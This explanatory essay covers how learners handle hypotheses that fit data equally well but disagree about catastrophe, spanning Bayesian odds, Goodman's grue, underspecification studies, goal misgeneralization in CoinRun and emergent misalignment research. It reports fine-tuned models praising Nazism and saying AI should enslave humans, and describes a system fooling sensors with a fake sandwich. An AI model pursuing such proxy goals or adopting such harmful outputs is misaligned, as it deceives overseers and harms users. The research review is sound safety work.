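# How a learner should act when hypotheses fit the data equally well but disagree about catastrophe

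## What does it mean for two hypotheses to fit the same data but disagree about danger?

In statistics and machine learning, a learner is anything that uses data to choose among hypotheses about the world and then predicts or acts on the result, such as a spam filter or a doctor diagnosing a patient from test results. Several hypotheses usually fit the data equally well. Most of the time this doesn't matter, because they all lead to the same action, but it becomes a problem when one hypothesis implies that a planned action is harmless and another implies that it would be a disaster. Philosophers of science, statisticians, decision theorists and AI safety researchers have each worked on part of this problem, mostly under different names.

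### Why more data may change nothing

A *hypothesis* here is a candidate account of how the world works, what goal somebody intended, or what counts as harm. It must give a probability to each thing the learner might observe. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis H, P(D | H), is the probability that H gives to the data D the learner actually observed. The *prior*, P(H), is the probability the learner gives to H before taking the data into account, and the *posterior*, P(H | D), is the probability it gives to H afterwards.

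Bayes' rule connects them. For two rival hypotheses A and B, the convenient form is a ratio:

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The posterior odds are the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* stresses that the evidence affects the posterior odds only through the likelihood ratio. When the observations are independent, the likelihood ratio for all the data is the product of the ratios for each observation.

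Now suppose that A and B give the same probability to every observation. Each ratio is then 1, so a learner that began with odds of 99 to 1 for A keeps those odds however much data it sees. Such hypotheses are *observationally equivalent* on the data in question. Even a very small difference in likelihood would eventually overcome those odds. If B gave each observation a probability just one per cent higher than A did, the two hypotheses would be equally probable after about 462 observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the intuition that someone who is twice as confident in one possibility as in another, and then learns something that is true in both, should stay twice as confident.

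Often a learner can defend only a range of priors, not an exact one. This is usually tolerable, because strong evidence turns a wide range of priors into a narrow range of posteriors. But when two hypotheses fit the data equally well, the data can't narrow the range. If a learner can justify only that the odds for A lie somewhere between 9 to 1 and 999 to 1, no amount of such data will let it justify anything more precise. Uncertainty that a learner can't justify summarizing as a single probability is called *ambiguity*, or Knightian uncertainty. One way to represent it is with a *set of priors*, all of which the learner continues to consider.

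### A harmless and a catastrophic hypothesis

For example, a maintenance program might be about to wipe a disk without ever having observed the result of doing so. Under hypothesis A, the disk holds leftover files, and wiping it is harmless and useful. Under hypothesis B, it holds the only copy of a hospital's records, and wiping it is catastrophic. Everything the program has seen is equally probable under both hypotheses, so its probabilities are still the ones it started with, 0.99 for A and 0.01 for B.

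A *catastrophe* here is a loss that later good performance cannot make up for. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a deadly crash by driving more safely afterwards.

The agent has three actions. "Proceed" gives a reward of 10 under A and −L under B, where L is a positive number left open for now. "Hold" gives 0 under either hypothesis. "Ask" reveals which hypothesis is true but subtracts 1 from the reward. The agent then takes the better of the other two actions, so it proceeds under A, for 10 − 1 = 9, and holds under B, for 0 − 1 = −1.

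| Payoff | Under A (probability 0.99) | Under B (probability 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 10 | −L |
| Hold | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 9 | −1 |

The *expected value* of an action is the average of its payoffs under the different hypotheses, weighted by the probability of each hypothesis. For "ask", this is 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × (−1) = 8.9. A *policy* is a rule that specifies an action for every situation the agent might meet, and its expected value is defined the same way.

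Another way to compare actions is by *regret*, which is how much worse an action does under a hypothesis than the best action under that hypothesis. The best action under A is to proceed, with a payoff of 10, and the best under B is to hold, with a payoff of 0. Subtracting each payoff from the best one in its column gives the second table.

| Regret | Under A | Under B |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | L |
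| Hold | 10 | 0 |
| Ask | 1 | 1 |

No row has a zero in both columns. What the agent should do depends on the size of L, how much we trust the figure 0.01, and the decision rule. The rules in use lead to different choices.

The example is easier than many real cases because the agent's question always gets a true answer and B is on its list of hypotheses. A posterior ranks only the hypotheses that somebody has formulated, and a hypothesis with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero whatever the evidence. An agent that never considered B would therefore proceed without recognizing the risk. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true hypothesis is on the list with a prior above zero.

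### Grue, and where the 0.01 comes from

If the data cannot change the odds between A and B, then the 0.01 came from somewhere else. Philosophers studied this problem long before machine learning researchers did. Nelson Goodman gave it its best-known form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with the invented colour word "grue". An object is grue if someone observes it before some future time t and it is green, or if nobody observes it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far was green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both gave those observations a probability of 1, but the first predicts that an emerald first observed after t will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue.

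Goodman argued that "green" is simpler than "grue" only relative to the vocabulary one starts from. If one takes "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" (blue if observed before t, otherwise green) as basic, then "green" becomes the compound, meaning grue if first observed before t and bleen otherwise. His own solution was to favour words with a long record of successful use in prediction. In Bayesian terms, that is an argument for a prior based on something other than the emeralds.

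Modern proposals have the same problem. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggests a simplicity prior, which halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit needed to write it down in some language. The choice of language then matters, as it did for Goodman. Switching between general-purpose programming languages can change a hypothesis's length by at most roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. But odds of 99 to 1 correspond to fewer than seven bits, and no realistic translator is that short. A simplicity prior can justify neglecting hypotheses that are vastly more complicated than their rivals, but it is a much weaker reason for giving a catastrophic hypothesis a probability of 0.01 rather than 0.3.

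Bayesians disagree about which priors are permissible. Subjective Bayesians permit any prior that obeys the laws of probability. Objective Bayesians want credence spread evenly unless there is a reason not to, so with only two hypotheses and no such reason, B would get a credence of 0.5.

### The tank classifier and the problem of noticing

Machine learning has a folk tale with the same structure. In Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's 1992 version, the US army trained an early neural network to distinguish photographs of woods with partly hidden tanks from photographs of the same woods without tanks. The network did well, even on photographs held back from training, but failed completely on a new batch. It had learned to detect shadows, because the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one.

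The tank story is probably not true. Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected versions going back decades and found that they contradict one another on the weather, the nationality of the tanks and what the network had learned. The story most likely began with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked from the audience at a conference in the 1960s. A real project of that period did recognise tanks in aerial photographs, but its published account mentions no such failure. A less dramatic story comes from a named source, the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, who recalled a classifier in his laboratory that sorted insects by the size of the air bubbles in the microscope slides, because technicians had prepared the slides for different species on different days.

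People still tell the story because its logic is sound, whether or not it happened. The hypotheses "tank", "sunny day" and "bright picture" fit the labelled photographs equally well. The training set contained no *distinguishing situations*, in which the rival hypotheses give different answers, such as a photograph of a tank under a cloudy sky.

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues turned the tank story into a research problem called *inductive ambiguity identification*, a name they took from an earlier agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. The task is to build a learner that recognises when its training data leave the right answer seriously under-determined and then asks a human, but only when necessary. Given the tank photographs, such a learner would recognise that it had never seen a tank on a cloudy day and would ask about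 one. They also set an unusually strict standard, which a method that is right 95 per cent of the time would not meet, because a single error could be too many in the settings they had in mind.

Programming a learner to ask questions is easier than programming it to ask useful ones. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* describes how a conventional query-making learner could go wrong on the tanks. Brightness is a very simple concept, so the learner would probably find it first. It would then try to locate the exact boundary of that concept by showing the user random pixel fields at intermediate levels of light. The user would answer "not a tank" each time, and the learner would end up with a very precise threshold for the wrong concept. The designers wanted it to notice that the user might have meant something else. A Bayesian classifier could do this automatically if it contained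 a variable for how much the light level matters, but Taylor and colleagues concede that having the right variables is quite difficult in practice.

### What the hypotheses can be about

The tank hypotheses are about what the user meant, while A and B in the disk example are about a fact, what is on the disk. Bayes' rule works the same way for both, but the remedies differ.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes empirical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about how the world behaves, from *specification uncertainty*. A designer has specification uncertainty when they know how the world behaves, or what they prefer, but are unsure which code would express it because nobody has yet spent the time to write that code. A model of the world can involve both kinds, but uncertainty about the reward is, in this scheme, purely specification uncertainty. Better measurement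 of the world therefore will not remove it, and somebody has to spell out what they want.

Ambiguity about the goal can survive very careful training. Taylor and colleagues imagine teaching a system to put food in a room, using a camera, a weighing scale and a person who presses a button when food appears. Suppose the system could also make a fake sandwich that weighs the right amount and looks real from where the camera and the person are. "Put food in the room" and "make the sensors and the person report food" then fit every training example. The second is a *proxy goal*, which rewards the same behaviour as the intended goal in nearly all training situations but different behaviour elsewhere.

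*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines this formally. Two goals, an intended one and a proxy, are ambiguous on a set of training situations if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in each of those situations. They diverge substantially if there is some situation outside the set where every policy that is optimal for the proxy does very badly by the intended goal. An agent that is good at pursuing the proxy everywhere will behave optimally by the intended goal throughout training. A procedure that may return any capable agent with optimal training behaviour may therefore return this one, which will do very badly in the diverging situation. The lemma establishes that training can end this way, but how often it does is an empirical question.

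Hypotheses can also disagree about what counts as harm, even when the facts and the task are settled. Bengio argues against teaching the concept of harm from labelled examples because a learner would too easily overfit them. He would have the learner consider every interpretation of harm that is plausible given the whole record of human culture.

### How deep the equivalence goes

When two hypotheses fit the data equally well, "the data" can mean the data the learner already has, all the data it will collect if it keeps acting as it does now, or all the data anyone could collect.

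In the mildest case, which is very common, the hypotheses are equivalent only on the sample in hand. Machine-learning researchers use the term *Rashomon set* for a collection of models with nearly identical predictive performance. *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (2026) gives the example of a university with ten equally good admissions models. Under the paper's approach, the university would treat a prediction as ambiguous and refer it to a person if the models disagreed about the applicant or if small permissible changes to the application flipped the result. Near-equal accuracy is a looser condition than exactly equal likelihood, so a larger sample may well separate such models. A prediction that passes this test is unambiguous only relative to the class of models compared, because models that share a blind spot will agree with one another.

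Two hypotheses that agree on everything the current policy will produce are harder to tell apart, because waiting does not help. An agent that always holds will never observe the result of proceeding, so A and B will stay at 99 to 1. Proceeding would distinguish them at once, but if B is true, the agent would learn this by observing the catastrophe.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives a harmless example, using reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on small text puzzles. For example, a locked chest blocks the exit, and a key and a hammer lie beside it. Normally the key works 80 per cent of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a changed world the key never works and the hammer always does. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing". A failed attempt with the key is five times as probable in the changed world, so failures carry information about the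 key. But an agent that only tries the key would see the same run of failures if neither tool worked. Over 400 training runs, the expected share of the agent's own attempts that would include the new action and succeed predicted whether it learned to switch.

A policy can also lead to data unlike anything in training. Taylor and colleagues suggest that an enemy who learns of a tank detector will start disguising its tanks. Hypotheses that agreed on the old photographs may then disagree on new ones, when the detector is in use and its mistakes have consequences.

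Bengio points out that even infinite observational data can be compatible with several causal models. If two quantities rise and fall together, for example, the data may fit both a model in which the first drives the second and one in which the second drives the first. An experimenter can find out which model is right by setting one of the quantities directly, if the experiment is safe to run.

In the extreme case, two hypotheses agree on the probability of every outcome of every possible observation or experiment, so no data can distinguish them. Many such pairs are harmless. For example, doubling the value a person places on every outcome changes none of their choices, and the same help still suits them. Other pairs are dangerous. Someone who wants a thing and pursues it perfectly behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and gets every decision backwards, so an assistant that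 saw only their behaviour could not tell which of the two it was serving.

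## How often does training leave the choice open, and which hypothesis wins?

A simple experiment can show that training has left a choice open. Researchers train the same model on the same data several times, changing only the *random seed*, a number that determines the model's starting values and the order of the examples. If the finished models do equally well on ordinary tests but behave differently in unfamiliar situations, then the seed determined that behaviour, not the data.

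D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, ran this experiment on image classifiers, medical models and language models. They found that a training procedure can return many models that have equal test performance but behave differently in use, and they called this *underspecification*. They measured test performance on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. Then they ran *stress tests* on examples that differ from the training data in some way that matters in practice.

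### Equal scores, different behaviour

In one case the team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seeds. On held-out photographs they averaged 75.9 per cent correct, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those photographs the average fell to 19.7 per cent, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the clean photographs did not reliably predict its rank on the pixelated ones.

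Copies with nearly equal scores can also disagree on individual images. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show ordinary objects in unusual positions and settings, the copies all scored close to 26 per cent, but two copies disagreed on 51 per cent of the images on average. On ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object, they disagreed on 25 per cent. Much of the disagreement on ObjectNet must be between two wrong answers. That still matters if somebody acts on the answers, because one wrong answer may do much more harm than the other. A larger classifier, first trained on 300 million other images, was more accurate on every test, but its copies still varied far more on some corrupted images than on clean ones.

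In the second case, the team trained ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in the random starting values for *fine-tuning*, which is further training of an already trained model on a narrower task. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and the stress test used a fifth. Two of the copies matched predicted risk to actual disease almost identically on each of the four familiar cameras, but differed markedly on the fifth. Accuracy also varied more across the ten copies on the new camera than on the ordinary test set. The new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the ordinary test, but sampling noise alone would produce such a large difference in variation less than one per cent of the time. A clinic that chose a copy by its ordinary test score would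 therefore not know how well it would work with a new camera.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a better-known failure, in which a misleading feature improves the score. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions that they suspect are cancerous. A model must use the ink to get the best possible score on such photographs, so every copy will learn to use it, and removing the ink will lower accuracy. With underspecification, a model with the right behaviour would score just as well, but nothing in the training procedure favours it. Test scores therefore can't show whether a model has the right behaviour, but a designer who knows which behaviour is needed can often require it without losing accuracy.

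A simple epidemic model shows how two hypotheses can fit the same data but predict very different outcomes. Early in an outbreak nearly everyone is still susceptible, so the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person transmits the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10 (0.3 − 0.1), and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2 (0.7 − 0.5), so the two hypotheses fit the early case counts equally well. But the share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD, which is 30 per cent under the first hypothesis and less than 5 per cent under the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting program started.

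The Rashomon set contains every model whose expected error is within ε of the best available, where ε is a loss of accuracy that a designer would not notice or care about. Training produces one member of the set. Retraining with new random seeds produces a few more, but probably from a small part of the set, because it leaves the designer's other arbitrary choices unchanged, such as the learning rate and the number of examples in each batch. Researchers can sometimes build members deliberately. D'Amour and colleagues made 1,000 models that predict pressure inside the eye from genes, by choosing differently among genetic variants that nearly always occur together. The models did about equally well on British patients, and their ranking there was almost useless for predicting their ranking on non-British patients, with a correlation of 0.135, where 1 is perfect agreement.

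"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports underspecification in every application it examines. This shows that the problem is common, but not how often it occurs, because the researchers chose the applications and the stress tests. Nobody seems to have measured how often the models in a Rashomon set, which fit the data about equally well, disagree about something dangerous.

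### What later studies add

Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern and measured its practical effects. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, collected published figures on how much medical-imaging models vary from seed to seed. The standard deviations ranged from 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points and were typically about 1 point. They then simulated comparisons between two methods and found that a reader should see a difference of more than 3 points before believing that one method is better.

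A larger test set would not solve the problem. If each method varies by 1 point, the difference between them varies by √2, or about 1.4 points, however many patients the test includes. To keep the chance of a false claim below 5 per cent, the observed difference must be at least 1.645 times that, or 2.3 points. Sanchez and colleagues caution that their figures come from datasets of a few hundred patients and may overstate the variation on larger ones.

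*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer to predict who would be alive ten years later. Clinicians expect that a more advanced stage of cancer never improves a patient's chances if everything else stays the same. A neural network and a model built from decision trees both violated this expectation, but in different ways. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of seeds, because the two models were of different kinds. It is more telling that the researchers could force a model to meet the expectation without losing performance, because this means the data were also compatible with a sensible model.

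Networks trained from different seeds sometimes agree even when the data leave the choice open. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 images of three coloured digits, in which the colour of the ink tracked the size of the number. "Read the shape" and "read the colour" therefore fitted every image. The networks made no errors on held-out images. When the researchers edited one digit at a time so that its colour no longer matched its shape, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based ones in 26 per cent of cases. Labels computed purely from colour differ from the shape-based answers equally often, so the networks had apparently learned colour, and something in the training other than the data had favoured this unintended hypothesis.

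### The coin at the end of the level

Much the same can happen when a system learns a goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent's only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In all 100,000 computer-generated training levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" therefore earned the same reward throughout training, which made the second a proxy goal.

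When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. It still dodged enemies and jumped obstacles, so it had kept its skills. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, as distinct from the more ordinary failure in which a system does nothing sensible in an unfamiliar setting. The distinction matters for safety because a competent agent with the wrong goal can cause much worse outcomes than one that gets stuck.

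Raw scores can make the failure look like partial success. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A baseline agent, included to show how often an agent would pick up the coin just by passing it, collected it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at staying alive.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent pursued the coin far more reliably, and more random levels helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent that had seen the coin only within the rightmost 20 per cent of each level learned to find it anywhere.

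Two per cent is not a general threshold, though. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues always put cheese in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner was by then an imperfect proxy for the reward. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved that training for average reward permits an agent to pursue the proxy whenever levels that distinguish it from the true goal are rare compared with the shortfall from perfect play that the training tolerates.

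In one training run, the CoinRun agent learned two different wrong hypotheses, "reach the wall" in its *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow, and "move right" in its *actor*, which chooses the moves. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the end wall, and the presence of a coin there made no noticeable difference. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor had learned to seek the positions the critic rated highest, it would have stopped at the wall, but it passed through and kept moving right all 114 times it got there.

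### Insecure code and a broadly harmful assistant

The most discussed recent example comes from language models. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asked for help and the answer was code with a security flaw, given without comment or warning.

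At least two readings fit these examples. The narrow reading is that the model should write insecure code when asked for code, and the broad one is that it should be the sort of assistant that harms the people it works for. Both give much the same answers to coding requests, the only kind of request in the training data. A question unrelated to code is a distinguishing situation.

The researchers asked eight such questions, for example what the model would do as ruler of the world. They had another copy of GPT-4o grade each answer for harmfulness and discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time. It praised Nazi ideology, recommended illegal acts and said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o did none of this. The rate was about 50 per cent with the newer GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues named the effect *emergent misalignment*.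 The fine-tuned GPT-4o produced insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on coding tasks, but most of its answers to the eight questions stayed acceptable, so the broad reading did not fully win.

Betley and colleagues compared the model with three others. One learned from secure code, and another learned to comply with harmful requests (jailbreak fine-tuning). The third learned from the same insecure code, but the users explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. None of the three became broadly misaligned in the same way. The third comparison is the most informative because the answers in the training data were identical to the original model's. An assistant that gives flawed code to a teacher who wants it is being helpful, so those examples no longer support the broad reading. The researchers concluded that the assistant's apparent intent in the examples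 matters as well as the content.

Other groups have reproduced the effect with different models and data. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code reduced alignment in all four models tested: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found an increase of 13.4 percentage points on its alignment benchmark for GPT-4o and 23.1 points on a test of deception. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight sets caused broad misalignment, and subtly wrong advice caused more of it than obviously wrong advice. This fits the explanation in terms of intent, since subtle errors look more like an attempt to mislead, but the difference was small.

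Wang and colleagues also mixed correct answers into the training data and found broad misalignment only when at least 75 per cent of the code examples were insecure. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but that most of the apparent correction came from a difference in answer length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Conclusions about how long the effect lasts can therefore depend on incidental features of the data.

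### Why the broad reading beats the narrow one

Researchers can train a model to misbehave only in the narrow domain, but it takes extra effort. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Soligo and colleagues avoided broad misalignment by adding a KL-divergence loss, a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from a reference, such as those of the original model. This gave them a narrow solution to compare with the general one. *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), Intelligibberish's blog summary of that research, reports that the general solution reached a lower *loss* (the error that training tries to reduce), withstood small disturbances better, and had more influence on the model's behaviour on the kind of text used in its original training.

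If this is right, the two readings were never exactly tied. They agree on what a good answer looks like, but the general reading fits slightly better for a real network with limited training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for exceptions by varying the learning schedule for one narrow dataset. They found no strong runs that were better aligned overall and had a similar or lower training loss. Such a solution may still exist, but an ordinary developer is unlikely to find it by accident.

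Researchers disagree about what the general solution is. One popular account is that the model adopts a persona. Its original training text contained many malicious characters, and fine-tuning strengthens an internal feature that represents them. Wang and colleagues found such a feature, which they called a "toxic persona", and it became active on questions unrelated to code.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject this account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They collected 822 ordinary chat questions that a model could answer harmfully, and used the model's internal activations before fine-tuning to measure each question's distance from the centre of the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, models tended to give more harmful answers to the closer questions. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean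 that harm always fell as distance grew. It was close to zero in the original models. They found no such trend when they instead prompted a model to play an evil character, so fine-tuning does not seem to produce a wholesale change of character.

Li and colleagues also found that changing only the format of the training data, for instance by rewriting medical advice as computer code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5 per cent. They also found no single internal "misalignment direction". The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77, where 1 means identical), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. These results are strong evidence against a universal evil persona, but weaker evidence against a harmful character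 that takes hold mainly in contexts like those of the training data. The prediction is also weaker than the figure of −0.73 suggests, because the team plotted average scores for groups of up to 20 questions, and its automatic grader agreed only moderately with human graders.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes another explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. On this view the model does not have to learn the broad reading, because the harmful behaviour was already there. Betley and colleagues have evidence that this can't be the full explanation. They fine-tuned a version of a Qwen model that had never received safety training, and it became misaligned after training on insecure code but not after training on secure code. They had to put their questions inside a web program to get usable answers, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the contrast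 between the two kinds of code was clear.

### What does the choosing

In all these cases, several hypotheses fit the data equally or almost equally well, so something else must determine which one the network learns. Researchers usually attribute the choice to simplicity, shortcut features, earlier training or the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the network's parameters). These explanations overlap, and none covers every case.

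*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions over complicated ones that fit equally well. One proposed reason is that far more parameter settings produce simple functions, so training is more likely to arrive at one. Simplicity bias predicts that the simpler hypothesis will win consistently across random seeds. This fits well with the coloured digits and with CoinRun, where moving right is easier than locating a coin. It also gives some support to the broad reading of the insecure code, since "be harmful" is a shorter rule than "be harmful, but only when writing code".

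It is hard to say in advance what counts as simple. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Colour was evidently simpler than shape for that network, but this would have been hard to predict without running the experiment. This is Goodman's problem again, except that simplicity depends on the network's architecture rather than on the vocabulary. Simplicity alone also can't explain why 50 copies of one classifier would differ, or why the misalignment in Li and colleagues' models faded with distance when the simple rule "be harmful" contains no such condition.

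A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data for the wrong reason, like the ink around the lesions. On this account, networks will use whatever predictive feature is easiest to learn, whether or not the designer intended it. Similarly, an agent tends to learn a proxy that gives more frequent feedback than the real goal. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent needed keys to open chests but was rewarded only for opening the chests. It trained where keys were scarce, but when keys became plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

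The account identifies candidate shortcuts well but doesn't reliably predict how strongly a model will rely on them. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, a language model from 2018, and fine-tuned each of them 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The possible shortcut was gender. A model might rate "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". The correlation between the models' gender associations and actual employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while their scores on the task stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. The shortcut was available to every model, but the random seeds largely determined how much each one used it, and models that relied on it more were hardly any more accurate.

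Fine-tuning starts from the features a language model learned in *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of its training. Hypotheses that can reuse those features need smaller changes and should win. This explains why Li and colleagues could predict misaligned answers from the model before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues also found that activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards. In the BERT experiments, models that shared a pretraining seed tended to use gender to a similar degree, even after separate fine-tuning. But pretraining is itself underspecified. The five copies of BERT had learned from the same text and still differed, so part of the question becomes why pretraining produces the features it does. And if this explanation is right, the result depends on features that nobody can simply read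 off from the model.

The optimiser also affects which hypothesis wins, but even a precise rule for choosing among solutions can leave the behaviour to chance. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simple kind of network with more adjustable parameters than training examples, so that many settings fit the data perfectly. When started from zero, gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, always reaches the solution with the smallest parameters overall. However, the network also has a first layer of fixed random values, and two networks with different random layers had the same average error but made very different predictions. The researchers could find a small shift in the inputs that tripled the error of one and barely affected the other. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's actor and critic ended up with different proxies even though they learned together from the same games.

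An account based on the optimiser is most useful when one solution has a measurably lower loss, as the general solution seems to have in emergent misalignment, because it predicts that training will consistently favour that solution. When the losses are equal, it predicts only that the outcome will depend on something arbitrary.

None of these pressures takes account of how bad the resulting actions would be. The usual training objective is an average over the n training examples:

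(1/n) × [loss on example 1 + loss on example 2 + … + loss on example n]

Suppose that two hypotheses give the same answer on all n training examples and differ only in a situation the examples don't cover, where following the wrong one would cause harm of size L. Both have the same average training loss, whatever the value of L. L doesn't affect the length of a rule, the size of the parameters or the random seed either, so the same training run would return exactly the same model if L were a thousand times larger. A designer can give more harmful errors more weight in the average, but this only helps with errors that some training example exposes.

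D'Amour and colleagues studied a realistic case. Using the records of 703,782 patients, they trained 15 versions of a model that warns up to 48 hours ahead of acute kidney injury, a common and sometimes fatal complication of hospital stays. The versions received similar test scores. They then altered the test records by shifting the time of day and removing blood tests that were not needed for the diagnosis. Neither change should affect a model that has learned how kidneys fail rather than when hospitals order tests. Performance fell by different amounts across versions. After the changes, two versions that differed only in their seeds each reversed many of their decisions about whether to raise an alarm, mostly for different patients or at different times. Some of those reversals would mean a late warning or none at all. The test score measured how well the models ranked risks on ordinary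 records, so a hospital could not use it to tell which version would miss which patient.

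## Which ambiguities can more data settle, and which can it not?

The hospital's warning models had similar test scores, but the hospital might still learn which one to trust by waiting for patients on whom the models disagree and seeing what happens to them. Waiting works when ordinary events eventually produce a case where the hypotheses predict different outcomes. When they never do, somebody has to make an *intervention*, which means changing part of the system on purpose and observing what follows. Some hypotheses about a person's goals predict the same behaviour in every situation anybody could arrange, so neither waiting nor intervening will separate them.

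### When watching is not enough

Suppose an engineer notices that a pump and a warning lamp are always on or off together. Perhaps the pump switches the lamp on, or the lamp's circuit powers the pump. Both models predict the same observations in normal operation, so more of those observations cannot show which is right. Removing the bulb would distinguish them, because the pump would keep running under the first model and stop under the second. But if the pump cools a reactor, the engineer needs to know which model is right before removing the bulb, since the test could stop the cooling.

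Khanzadeh and colleagues, who trained the networks on coloured digits, prove a limit on what observation can achieve. They define a model's *interventional risk* as the share of permitted interventions whose outcome it predicts wrongly. Suppose two models fit all the observations but disagree about 40 per cent of the interventions. Wherever they disagree, any single prediction is wrong under at least one of them. A learner's risks under the two models must therefore total at least 40 per cent, so its risk is at least 20 per cent under one of them. In general, the worst-case risk is at least half the largest disagreement between any two models that fit. More observations can rule out some models, but they cannot distinguish between models that differ only on combinations that normal operation never produces.

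Their alternative starts from a list of all the candidate models that fit the data. The learner runs an intervention on which some of the models disagree, removes those that predicted the wrong outcome, and repeats. It stops when the remaining models agree on the outcome of every permitted intervention within a chosen distance of the observed state. If the true model was on the original list, every remaining model now predicts the right outcome for all of those interventions, including the ones nobody ran. This is because the true model never predicts a wrong outcome, so it is still on the list, and the other remaining models agree with it.

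If each intervention has a yes-or-no outcome and the candidates fall into eight groups with different predictions, any method needs at least three interventions in the worst case, because two yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most four groups. Finding the useful intervention that requires the fewest resources can be computationally hard, though it is manageable when each intervention changes only a few variables.

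Khanzadeh and colleagues used the method to find out what their digit networks were responding to. It needed an average of 13.6 edits per image, and the certificates held for every permitted edit whenever the correct account of the network was among the candidates. But some networks bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on, so certificates that covered interventions on that unit could be invalid without any warning. Twenty random checks exposed 69 per cent of the invalid certificates. The method therefore depends heavily on realizability, and a user should hold back some interventions to test whether it holds.

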